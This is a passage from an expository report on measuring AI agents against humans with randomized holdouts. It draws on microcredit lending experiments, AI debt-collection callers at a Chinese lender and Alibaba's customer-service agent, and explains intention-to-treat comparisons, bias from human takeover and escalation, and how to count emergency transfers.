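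A third of the loans were late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4% of them. Karlan and Zinman's *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* gives these figures but no estimate of profit, so it is unclear whether the bank gained by lending to the whole band.

### Why only the middle band enters the draw

The cost of testing loan applicants depends on how far their expected repayment rate falls below break-even. On the South African loan, four months of interest on $127 comes to about $60. If defaulters repay nothing and other costs are ignored, the lender breaks even when about 68% of borrowers repay. If it expects only 30% of some group to repay, 100 test loans to that group will lose about $7,100, and the lender will probably keep rejecting them. If it expects about 68% to repay but could be wrong by 15 points either way, 100 test loans cost almost nothing on average and could change its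 policy.

The lender learns little from randomizing applicants it would clearly approve, because it already lends to them and sees whether they repay. Refusing some of them at random would also lose good customers. Similarly, if a shop's refund agent already pays some kinds of request without review, the shop can audit those payments. It needs a holdout only for requests where it is still deciding whether to remove the reviewer.

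The two lenders set the lower edge of the band differently. In South Africa, officers used their own judgement to exclude 705 of the 1,492 people they had rejected. They did so before the random draw, so the comparison among marginal applicants is still fair. But another lender can't tell which of its own applicants the result applies to, because its officers might exclude different people. In Manila, a formula set the lower edge, so anyone who has the formula can identify the applicants who would have been in the band.

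Neither experiment shows what would happen to applicants far below the approval threshold, and trends among borderline applicants are a poor guide. Among the South African marginal loans, borrowers with low credit scores repaid 75% of their loans in full, compared with 68% for those with high scores. Extending that trend downwards would imply that the applicants whom officers labelled "egregious" were the safest. The difference is more likely due to the small samples, with fewer than 90 loans in each group, and to staff choosing which of the selected applicants got a loan.

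A lender that wants evidence on applicants below the approval cutoff can limit the size of each loan instead. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a Nigerian phone-based lender that approved 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, unless the application raised a fraud warning. The first loan offers ranged from about $3 to $36, so each default could cost the lender only a little. Among borrowers in the survey sample, 23% defaulted at least once. But people may treat a $15 loan differently from a $220 one, so such a test shows how low-scoring applicants repay small loans, but not necessarily how they would repay large ones.

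### When staff override the draw

Staff in South Africa refused 153 of the 325 applicants whom the program had selected for approval. Leaving these people out of the analysis because they never received a loan would bias the comparison, since staff didn't choose them at random. *Small individual loans and mental health* (Fernald, Hamad and colleagues, 2008) studied some of the same applicants and found that, among those selected for approval, the ones who got a loan had higher incomes and more education than the ones who did not. The group the program rejected contains both sorts of people, so it isn't comparable to only those who got loans. Removing awkward requests from a holdout causes the same kind of bias.

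Karlan and Zinman compare all applicants selected for approval with all those selected for rejection, regardless of what the branch then did. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

The bias can be large. Suppose a shop randomly assigns 200 refund requests to its agent alone and 200 to approval mode, with 160 easy requests and 40 awkward ones in each group. Working alone, the agent would make 8 errors on the easy requests and 12 on the awkward ones. In approval mode, 4 errors get through on the easy requests and 8 on the awkward ones. During the test, nervous staff take back 30 of the 40 awkward requests assigned to the agent alone and make 6 errors on them.

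| | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Agent's group, without the requests taken back | 170 | 11 | 6.5% |
| Agent's group as assigned | 200 | 17 | 8.5% |
| Agent's group if staff had never stepped in | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Without the 30 requests, the agent looks almost as good as approval mode, because its group has lost most of its hard cases while the other group has kept all of its own. Comparing the groups as assigned gives a gap of 2.5 percentage points, which is the true effect of sending requests to the agent at a desk where staff can still step in. The right figure depends on what the shop plans to do next. Karlan and Zinman argue that comparing the groups as assigned was right in South Africa, because lenders usually expand credit by urging branch staff to take more risk and leaving the decision to them. A shop that plans to keep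 people on hand to take over difficult requests is in a similar position.

If the shop plans to remove the staff altogether, it needs the 10% figure, which it cannot calculate from its records. It knows that the agent made 11 errors on 170 requests, but not what the agent would have done with the other 30, so the agent's overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 20.5%.

The gap between the groups divided by the share of requests that stayed with the agent is 2.5/0.85, or about 2.9 points. This is the effect on the requests that staff left with the agent, provided that assignment to the agent made no difference to the ones they took back. Karlan and Zinman use the same correction. They suggest doubling the measured effects to estimate what a loan did for someone who received one, because the draw changed the outcome for roughly half of the applicants selected for approval. Neither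 calculation estimates the effect on cases that staff overrode.

Comparing the groups as assigned was not enough to answer the lender's own question, because the researchers could survey people who had not borrowed but could not observe whether they would have repaid a loan. About 123 of the 172 marginal borrowers repaid in full. If staff had lent to all 325 people selected, the full repayment rate could have been as low as 38%, if none of the other 153 had repaid in full, or as high as 85%, if all of them had. The lender learned that marginal loans can be profitable when staff choose among the applicants, but it learned very little about what would happen if it approved all of them.

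A later trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina avoided most overrides by changing the order of the steps. Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues (2012), in *The Impacts of Microcredit*, asked loan officers to name applicants they would normally reject but might accept if they could take slightly more risk. A loan committee vetted these people, and 1,196 of 1,241 went forward. Researchers in London then drew lots to select about half of them for loans. Staff could still exclude anyone they thought unsuitable, but they did so before they knew who would get a loan, so the exclusions affected both groups equally. The lender also paid officers about $6 for each marginal loan to make up for the extra work and the risk to their bonuses. Fewer than 1.5% of those selected refused the loan.

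A refund desk could follow the same order by letting staff exclude requests before the draw if they record the reason. Staff would still need to be able to take back a request that was going badly, but should have to do this less often.

Tampering with the random assignment is harder to repair. In Manila, an officer at one branch found the scoring program's files and changed both the assignments and the applicants' data. The researchers discovered this by checking the share of applicants assigned to approval and comparing handwritten applications with the database. The original assignments could no longer be trusted, so the groups could not be soundly compared as assigned. Karlan and Zinman dropped all of that branch's applicants, approved and rejected. This shrank the sample but kept the groups in the other eight branches comparable.

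### Whether the loans were a favour

One defence of the South African experiment is that the people selected for approval got something they had asked for, while the people selected for rejection lost nothing, because officers had already turned down all 787 applicants before the draw. This defence is less convincing for Manila, where the software randomly rejected 214 people with scores of 46 to 59, although it approved most people in that range. Before the experiment, a committee had decided on applications at weekly meetings, and it would probably have approved some of the 214.

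The South African loans seem mostly to have helped borrowers. Six to twelve months after applying, people selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those selected for rejection. Their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and about 7 points more likely to be above the poverty line, although the poverty result is less certain. Two years after the experiment, there was no sign that the loans had damaged their credit scores. Karlan and Zinman suggest that the money helped people keep their jobs through emergencies such as a car breaking down. Even so, 11 points is a very large effect for an offer of about $127 that only half the group received, and answers to a separate question about leaving a job differed by only about 3 points between the groups.

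The loans also seem to have caused stress. Fernald and colleagues found high stress without high depression in 15% of the applicants selected for approval and 6% of those selected for rejection. They had answers from only 237 people, partly because a software fault dropped the mental health questions from about half the interviews.

The Manila results are less clearly beneficial. One to two years later, the owners selected for approval had fewer businesses and about 30% fewer paid employees than those selected for rejection. Their overall well-being was slightly lower, though this could be chance. But 47% said they could get 10,000 pesos from friends or family in an emergency, compared with 37% of the rejected group. Karlan and Zinman think owners may have used the credit to let go of unproductive workers, but they allow that some may have borrowed unwisely and had to cut back.

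In Bosnia, where the trial coincided with the financial crisis, Augsburg and colleagues found no rise in household income, and the lender lost an average of $268 per marginal borrower on loans of about $1,000. *Increasing Access to Microcredit to Encourage Business Start-up and Participant Welfare*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, adds that borrowers' children aged 16 to 19 were 9 percentage points less likely to attend school. Less-educated households spent 15% less on food at home.

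A lender could not have known in advance which of these results it would get, so people's applications were weak evidence that approval would help them. The South African applicants also lacked information that might have changed their minds. They did not know that an officer had first rejected them as a poor risk, or that a computer had then selected them at random. The lender also did not tell them the annual interest rate, and the law did not require it to. About 49 of the 172 borrowers had not repaid in full by May 2005. The lender usually pursued people who fell behind, including through frequent calls from collection agents, court summonses and deductions from wages.

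A university ethics panel approved withholding some information from applicants. The Bosnian lender, by contrast, told applicants that they would not normally qualify and that they had a 50% chance of a loan. Augsburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are in a study may behave differently, but almost everyone selected for a loan took it.

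## AI debt callers on a random sample of late loans in China

In 2018, a large online consumer lender in China gave part of its debt collection to AI callers. Every month, it drew a random sample of late loans to compare them with its human staff. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed loans that fell late between April 2021 and November 2022 and followed each one for at least a year. Among published tests, the lender's monthly sampling is the closest match to a holdout that runs continuously.

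The AI callers understood speech and answered in a voice that borrowers could easily tell was synthetic. On each call, the AI confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories and gave a matching reply. If a borrower asked for more time, it offered until the end of the day, but no later. Nobody approved a reply before the borrower heard it, so the AI worked unsupervised.

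Staff in the comparison group made the calls themselves, so the test compares an AI with people doing the same job. In a refund holdout, the comparison group's staff instead approve the agent's proposals. The test also measures money collected instead of counting errors. Choi and colleagues add up what each borrower paid towards the late instalment, discount it at 24% a year (the usual interest rate on the loans) and divide it by the amount overdue. A gap of 12 percentage points therefore means the AI collected about 12 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue.

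### The monthly draw

Human callers phoned every borrower who was late for the first time. From the second time on, AI callers handled debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left, and nearly all of these debts stayed with them. Each month, the lender took a random 10% of the larger debts that were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of this sample from day 2 to day 5 after the due date, and human callers took over on day 6. Human callers handled the other half from day 2 onwards. The sample contained 147,424 cases, with a median of 6,600 yuan of principal left.

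Most of the remaining 90% also went to AI or human callers at random, but with probabilities that depended on the case. The lender was already using the AI system, so the test gave it a clean comparison without exposing borrowers to an untried system.

A borrower in the sample who fell behind a third time normally got the same type of first caller as before. By then the two groups might no longer have been alike, because the earlier calls could have affected who fell behind again. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the groups only from the second late payment, when any differences between them were due to chance. Any company that carries a customer's assignment over to later cases likewise has to compare its groups from the point of random assignment.

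### Four days of AI calls and a year of them

By day 5, the AI callers had collected 38.9% of the overdue money and the human callers 51.0%, a gap of 12 percentage points. People then took over the AI's cases in a handback, which is the return of a case from an agent to a person after a set time or event. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30.

Handing the AI's cases back to human callers kept the lender's loss small. Weighted by debt size, the average case that began with AI had brought in about 220 yuan less than the average human-called case by day 5, but only about 11 yuan less after a year. Across the roughly 74,000 cases that began with AI, the final loss was about 775,000 yuan, or $110,000, before subtracting the wages the lender saved.

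But the handback also changed what the test measured. Let Y(a, b) be the share of a debt that the lender collects when caller *a* handles days 2 to 5 and caller *b* handles the rest, with A for AI and H for a person. After day 5, the random sample estimates

E[Y(A, H)] − E[Y(H, H)].

A lender that wants to replace its callers altogether needs

E[Y(A, A)] − E[Y(H, H)],

and no debt in the AI group reveals Y(A, A) beyond day 5. The 12-point gap is good evidence of how the AI did alone for four days. The 0.8-point gap describes four days of AI followed by more than three weeks of human calls, and a lender that took it as the cost of a month of AI calls would be badly wrong.

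The small debts help here because they stayed with the AI. A debt of 299 yuan is much like a debt of 301 yuan, yet AI callers kept the first and people took over the second by day 6. The lender never disclosed the rule, so borrowers had no reason to aim for one side of the line. Choi and colleagues fit a line to the collections on each side of 300 yuan and measure the jump where the two lines reach it. This method is a regression discontinuity design. If X is the principal left, the jump is

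lim(x↑300) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↓300) E[Y | X = x].

The comparison at 300 yuan measures the effect of the rule as long as nothing else that matters jumps there. Borrowers' credit scores, ages and overdue amounts showed no jump. Debts did bunch around 300 yuan, with 2,042 in the half yuan up to it and 1,317 in the half yuan above it, but they also bunched at 200 and 400. Leaving out every debt within 2 yuan of 300 barely changed the results.

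| Days past due | Gap in the random sample (points) | Gap at the 300-yuan line (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 360 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

For loans that stayed with the AI, the gap between AI and human callers kept widening for a month. It then narrowed, partly because the humans called less often while the AI kept calling almost twice a day all year.

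Even this comparison only partly separates AI from people, because about 80% of debts just above the line also began with AI, and about 60% were still with it on days 4 and 5. The jump therefore mostly compares debts kept by AI callers with debts later moved from AI to people. After a year, that move had recovered close to 5 more yuan per 100 overdue on debts of this size. The overlap also makes the early gap look smaller. On day 2, crossing the line changed the caller for only about a fifth of debts, so dividing 3.8 by 0.2, the correction that Karlan and Zinman used for overridden loans, suggests a first-day gap of about 19 points for those debts.

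To test longer periods of AI calling on larger debts, a lender could randomize the day it returns each debt to human callers. It might return most debts on day 6 and a small random share on day 15 or day 30. Each debt in the late group would cost the lender more, but the lender could directly measure how the AI performs over those weeks.

### What remained after the handback

Human callers had 355 days to recover the money that the AI had failed to collect, but they never fully closed the gap. It fell from 12 points to 2 in the first ten days, then changed little between day 30, when it was 0.76 points, and day 360, when it was 0.69. A lender that looked only at the first ten days might have expected the gap to reach zero.

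A holdout large enough to show immediate harm can be too small to show lasting harm. With 147,424 cases, the gap at one year is 4 standard errors from zero. With a tenth as many, it would have been only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the lender couldn't have distinguished it from chance. The gap on day 5 would still have been 16 standard errors from zero.

Borrowers who first heard from an AI were also more likely to be late again. Among borrowers with another monthly payment due, 62.7% of those first called by an AI were late with it, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people. On the twelfth payment, the figures were 50.5% and 49.2%. Over the year, the differences add up to about one extra late payment for every five borrowers. Records of the debt the AI was calling about would not have included these later payments.

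Choi and colleagues interpret the later payments as a sign that AI calls alienate borrowers from the lender. The carried-over assignments could also explain part of the pattern. Borrowers who started with AI normally got AI calls again the next time they fell behind, so by the twelfth payment some had been through several rounds. Repeated rounds can't explain the gap on the very next payment, which was the largest of the twelve, because borrowers had to miss that payment before a new round could begin.

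It is also unclear whether the AI did harm or just failed to help. Laudenbach and Siegel report in *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) that late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank employee were less likely to fall behind again than those who did not. If talking to a person early helps, the AI group may have done worse just because they had that conversation later.

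Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start does lasting damage by looking at cases that only people handled. Borrowers first called on a weekend paid 1.5 points less on the first day, and those first called by an inexperienced caller paid about 1.1 points less. Both gaps disappeared within days, which the researchers take as a sign that AI contact is uniquely damaging. They admit the evidence is only suggestive, because even these human callers did much better than the AI.

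The test is weaker than that admission implies. The AI's lasting loss was about 8% of its first-day loss. If a weak human start caused a lasting loss in the same proportion, it would be about 0.1 points, too small for either comparison to detect. The results are therefore consistent with either a harm specific to AI or a general harm from starting badly.

### Small debts and large ones

The Chinese lender permanently assigned only its smallest debts to AI, which limited the loss on each debt, as Adyen's cap on payments and the Nigerian lender's small first loans did. At the 300-yuan line, the average overdue payment was about 143 yuan, so even a gap of 4.6 percentage points cost the lender less than 7 yuan (about $1) per debt.

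But only about 5% of all late debts are below 300 yuan, and the regression discontinuity estimate applies to debts close to that cutoff. The random sample covers much larger debts, but the AI callers handed those debts back. Neither design shows what would happen if AI callers kept a debt of 6,600 yuan for a year.

The two designs even lead to different conclusions about which borrowers most need a human caller. In the first few days, both designs showed the smallest gap for borrowers to whom the lender had given low credit scores. After a year, low-score borrowers at the 300-yuan line had the largest gap, while the gap for high-score borrowers had shrunk to about 2 points. In the random sample, the lasting gap was smallest for low-score borrowers and largest for high-score borrowers.

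The likely reason is that, from day 6, people collected low-score debts in the random sample that the AI had not. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers with high scores mostly need a reminder, which an AI can give, while those with low scores need persuading. If the same is true of large debts, a lender that used the random sample to decide which borrowers to leave with AI would choose the wrong ones.

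The size of the debt also affects whether the AI is worth using. A minute of calling costs about 1.2 yuan in fixed salary during the first ten days, whether the debt is 100 yuan or 10,000. Once Choi and colleagues subtract callers' pay, the gap at the 300-yuan line is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about eight months. In the random sample, with larger debts weighted more heavily, AI followed by people still trails people alone by 0.39 points after a year. These calculations exclude the costs of recruiting and training staff and developing the software.

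Debt size alone may not explain the difference between the two designs, because the length of AI calling also differs. Within the random sample, the early gap grew with the amount overdue, but the lasting gap was largest for overdue amounts between 800 and 1,500 yuan. A linear extrapolation from the early results would therefore have predicted the wrong group for the largest lasting gap. Reweighting the small debts to match the large ones on age or credit score can't make up for the missing evidence on large debts, because the data contain hardly any that stayed with AI.

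### Errors that collected money does not show

Human callers sometimes collected more by putting more pressure on borrowers. Customers named two emergency contacts when they registered, typically parents or colleagues, who had no legal duty to pay. Before April 2022, the share of calls made to these contacts by day 4 was 19 percentage points higher for human callers in the random sample than for the AI. The lender then stopped making any such calls before day 5. The gap in collections through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4 points after this change. Some of the fall may be due to newer versions of the AI, but the timing suggests that part of the human advantage came from calls to relatives and colleagues.

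Such calls count as good work when performance is measured by money collected. That measure also misses faults in the AI's own conversations. In one transcript that Choi and colleagues reproduce, someone says their mother isn't around, and the AI tells them she has a severely overdue bill. In another, a friend explains for the second time that the borrower is in detention, and the AI replies with directions for using the lender's app.

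Debt collection rules elsewhere prohibit some of this. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes legal requirements that a collector confirm it is speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt. The news site Futurism, citing reporting by WIRED, describes AI agents in the United States that call people about debts they have already settled. If such a person refuses to pay, the payment records look the same as when an agent fails to persuade someone who does owe money. To count errors, a lender has to audit a random sample of calls as well as the payments.

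The callers' own records of promises are also unreliable. The AI recorded a promise to pay in 44% of the first calls that borrowers answered, and human callers did so in 65%. However, human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. A research assistant also read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found a promise in only 84.

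Payments, which don't depend on anyone's labels, support the same conclusion. On the day of that first answered call, 27% of borrowers who had spoken to an AI paid something, compared with 45% of those who had spoken to a person. Among borrowers who promised to pay, 34% of those who had promised an AI kept the promise that day, compared with 54% of those who had promised a person.

### Six versions in twenty months

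The 12-point gap is an average over six versions of the AI caller. The lender upgraded the software five times during the study, mainly to improve its speech recognition and understanding. Each time, the lender temporarily ran the old and new versions together and randomly assigned cases to them.

The fourth version, which the lender introduced in September 2021, was the only upgrade that clearly changed collections by day 5. It had collected 3 points more by then than the first version, so an estimate based on the first would have understated the fourth's performance by about a quarter of the gap.

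By day 10, the fourth version's advantage had disappeared, because it had left harder cases for the people who took over on day 6. A lender that judged the upgrade by the total collected by day 10 would have seen no benefit. But the extra money collected by day 5 might matter a good deal to a lender planning to leave debts with AI.

The lender could update an old estimate by adding the measured effect of each upgrade, but the uncertainty grows with every addition. The measured changes by day 5 from the first version to the fourth, the fourth to the fifth, and the fifth to the sixth add up to about 3 points. If the three comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the sixth version might have closed more than half of the original gap or none of it.

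A new random sample gives a more precise estimate. The random sample took in about 7,400 cases a month, enough to measure the current gap between AI and human callers on day 5 to within about 2 points. The main advantage of running the holdout continuously is that the lender can measure this gap without knowing how much each upgrade changed the AI, provided it records which version made each call and doesn't combine results across versions without checking.

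Lasting harm is harder to track because it takes a year to measure. The lender had retired the fourth version by March 2022, before any of that version's borrowers had reached the one-year mark. Choi and colleagues found no sign that the fourth version did less lasting damage than the first, but they had so few cases per version that they could have missed a real improvement.

Measures taken from the calls are available sooner than repayment data, but they were a poor substitute for it. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was about 11 percentage points higher with the fourth version than with the first, and the fourth also collected more money. The share was about 8 points lower with the fifth version than with the fourth, but the money collected by day 5 did not clearly change.

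### Voice agents since the study

These AI callers relied on scripts and a fixed set of categories, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents built on language models. Newer systems also make different mistakes. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to concede too much compared with human negotiators, whereas the Chinese lender's AI could not give a borrower more than the rest of the day to pay.

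An estimate still applies only to the model that was tested. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent or to one of two sales agents. The agents had the same interface, tools and safeguards but used different models. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, the rate of purchases and other conversions was 21.6% higher with the model that Tannenbaum's company sells than with a leading general-purpose model. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the comparison leaves out visitors who ignored the agents. But the result suggests that changing only the model can alter outcomes considerably.

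Smaller changes, such as a new voice, disclosure or procedure, can also make an old estimate unreliable even if the model stays the same. Across five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, found no single best voice. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and whether the call came on a weekday. In a trial with 11,000 truck drivers, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found that responses fell by about 11% when the caller disclosed that it was a chatbot. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note that in debt collection, every creditor turns the law into its own procedure and keeps revising it.

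There are some signs that newer agents would do better with borrowers. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that job applicants interviewed by a voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, surveyed 3,514 people in eleven European countries about their reactions to human and AI collectors. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, respondents felt less judged by the AI, although people in Spain and Poland more strongly preferred a human where trust and empathy were involved. The survey measured attitudes rather than repayment, and two of the researchers work for a collection firm.

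In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted with either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. This more recent experiment gives reason to doubt, at least for written persuasion, Choi and colleagues' suggestion that persuading people to do something costly might remain a human strength.

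The result may not carry over to phone calls. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive than expert debaters when it could send long messages almost instantly, but only matched them when it had to write at human speed and length. Spoken conversation imposes a similar limit. The fundraising advantage also didn't last. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

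## Alibaba's AI agent on routine customer service chats

On Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, a person took over a chat from an AI agent when the chat seemed to be going badly, whereas the Chinese lender took debts back from its AI callers on a fixed day, regardless of how the calls had gone. A transfer from agent to person during a case is called an escalation, and the agent, a monitor or a person can trigger it. Escalations protect customers, but they also remove difficult cases from the agent, so the cases it finishes alone are a poor guide to its ability.

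*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Taobao relies on about 38,000 remote gig workers to answer customers whom a simple chatbot could not help. The workers follow written decision trees and typically have three chats open at once. The agent, built on a language model, dealt only with standardized problems. It identified the problem from the order and the chat history, asked follow-up questions and applied the same decision trees as the workers.

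Alibaba used employee IDs to randomly divide 647 selected workers into two groups. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on chats that Alibaba classed as AI-eligible and handled all their other chats themselves. The 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the test, and 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible. Chats in both groups carried the eligibility label, so the researchers could compare eligible chats between the groups.

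### Slower repairs, faster chats and a gain elsewhere

Wang and colleagues compare how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August and the test period. Relative to the control group, eligible chats in the treatment group became about 15% shorter, which they report as 16.8%, a difference in logarithms. Customer ratings of these chats, on a scale from one to five, fell by 0.412 points. The agent dates from 2024, and customers might rate a current one differently.

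The share of eligible chats after which the customer came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 5.2), which could be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made no material difference to whether problems were resolved, but their data don't rule one out. When they grouped the chats by hour instead of by day, the estimate was almost the same, at 2.5 points, but was statistically significant.

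A company can avoid this ambiguity by deciding before the test how large a rise it would accept, then checking whether the interval excludes a larger rise. With a limit of 2 points, this agent would not have passed. Alibaba extended the agent to all its workers the day after the test ended, when customers from the test's last week could still come back. The rollout also left no control group for measuring slower effects.

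On chats that the agent never touched, treated workers' ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this spillover to attention. While handling these chats, treated workers switched to other chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one. For a typical worker, that adds up to about four minutes a day, which the agent could plausibly have saved by taking on about 3 of the worker's 45 or so daily chats.

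Pay may also have played a part. Under the new process, workers' pay for eligible chats depended only on volume, but they earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, so they had a financial reason to put their effort into those.

The spillover raised ratings by only 0.091 points per chat, but it affected 94.2% of chats. Ratings fell by 0.412 points in the 5.8% that the agent handled. Weighted by number of chats, the net change is a gain of about 0.06 points. The estimate for all chats together is similar, at 0.055, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A company that looked only at the agent's own chats would miss the gain in the others. The number of chats each worker had open at once did not change during the test, so the gain may disappear if a company uses the time saved to give each worker more chats.

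### The 35% of chats that the agent finished alone

The agent sent messages to customers without anyone approving them first, but a worker supervised each eligible chat and could take over at any time, so this was not an unsupervised test of whole chats. Two monitoring programs could also transfer the chat to the worker, one when it detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages and the other when it detected that requests had moved beyond what the agent could handle.

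The agent started 11,507 chats. To study the escalations, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of them with similar chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. The table gives the differences between the two groups, with differences in duration converted from logarithms to percentages.

| How the chat went | Agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
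| Technical alarm, person took over | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| Emotional alarm, person took over | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker took over without an alarm | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |

The 3,874 chats without escalation look like a test of the agent alone. They were much faster than the matched human chats and no more likely to lead to a repeat contact, but customers rated them 0.858 points lower. Weighted by the number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated more than they disliked its solutions.

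However, these chats are a selected group. The matching used twelve variables, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. These variables describe the situation before the agent had done much, but escalation depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose human workers would average a rating of 4.0 on chats that stay simple and 3.0 on chats that turn difficult. Both kinds are equally common, and the first message gives no clue which kind a chat will be. The agent finishes only simple chats and averages 3.2, so its true loss on them is 0.8 points. The matched human chats include both kinds and average 3.5, so the comparison shows a loss of only 0.3.

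The bias is in the opposite direction for emotional alarms. The chats with these alarms include only customers who showed frustration or doubt, whereas many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm. Part of the 0.93-point gap would therefore appear even if the agent had done nothing wrong. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing people by something that happened after treatment usually has no causal meaning, because the treatment can affect who ends up in each group.

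Even a perfect match would only measure the agent's performance on the chats it was allowed to finish. About 73% of those were questions about payments, compared with 41% of the chats that ended in a technical alarm. Let Y(1) mark an error by the agent alone, as before, and let M equal 1 if the chat escalates under normal supervision. Then

E[Y(1)] = 0.35 × E[Y(1) | M = 0] + 0.65 × E[Y(1) | M = 1].

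The test provides evidence of the agent's error rate on the chats it finished, but not of what its error rate would have been on the chats a person took over. If the agent made errors in 10% of the chats it finished, its error rate on all eligible chats could be anywhere from 3.5% to 68.5%.

### Switching off takeover at random

Alibaba could have measured the missing average by leaving a small random share of the escalating chats with the agent. Both monitoring programs would keep running. When one first raised an alarm, or when a worker clicked to take over, the software would usually transfer the chat to the worker, but in a few randomly chosen cases the agent would continue to the end.

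Suppose that 350 of 1,000 eligible chats never lead to an alarm or a click, and the agent makes an error in 14 of them. A company that looked only at these 350 chats would estimate an error rate of 4%. The software leaves 10% of the other 650 with the agent, which makes an error in 26 of those 65 (40%). Counting each of the 65 ten times gives an estimated error rate of (14 + 26 × 10)/1,000, or 27.4%, for all eligible chats, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 35%.

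One random draw has to cover the whole chat, as with repeated attempts at a card payment. The company can set a lower probability of leaving the chat with the agent for emotional alarms than for technical ones, since leaving an angry customer with the agent probably does more harm. Workers may click less often once they learn that a click doesn't always work, but this doesn't bias the estimate as long as every click leads to a draw with a known probability.

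This design would also measure how much human takeover helps, the main subject of the Alibaba study. Chats that the software transfers and chats it leaves with the agent have the same history up to the alarm, so any later difference is due to the takeover or to chance.

The evidence on this point is hard to interpret. Workers who took over after an emotional alarm averaged 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after other escalations, and were less likely to take the initiative. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains that workers make less effort because they know how hard it is to win back a frustrated customer. But emotional alarms also came later in the chat, when there may have been less left to discuss, and workers' pay for these chats did not depend on quality. The difference may have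 arisen because the monitoring program was too slow.

### Counting the emergencies

Some chats have to go to a person regardless of their random assignment, such as when a customer threatens self-harm or the agent is about to send a large sum to the wrong account. The company should write a short list of such emergencies before the test and transfer every chat that involves one. Because it won't see how the agent would have finished these chats, it also has to decide how to count them.

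Drug trials face the same question when a patient gets much worse and needs rescue treatment. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline, sets out five strategies for handling such events. *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* (Leach, Aban and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a disease that weakens the muscles. In the 14 trials it lists, between none and about a quarter of patients needed rescue, and most of the trials had no stated strategy. If rescue works and the analysis doesn't account for it, a group that often needed rescue can look nearly as healthy as one that seldom did. Human takeover can likewise make a weak agent look almost as good as the staff.

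Suppose the agent handles 1,000 chats with takeover switched off and 40 become emergencies. The agent makes an error in 70 of the other 960. People finish the 40 emergency chats and leave 10 of those customers with the wrong result.

| How the emergencies count | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70 of 960 | 7.3% |
| By the final result | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Each one as an error | 110 of 1,000 | 11.0% |

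If the company leaves out the emergencies, its results describe only chats that never become emergencies, which it can't identify in advance. Trial statisticians call a similar approach a principal stratum strategy. Counting the final result, known as a treatment policy strategy, suits a company that will keep the emergency transfers. This is the intention-to-treat approach that Karlan and Zinman used. Counting every emergency as an error, known as a composite strategy, suits a company that wants to know how often the agent can do the job without help. The company can handle ratings the same way. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of assigning the worst possible value to a patient who needed extra medication, which here would be a rating of one.

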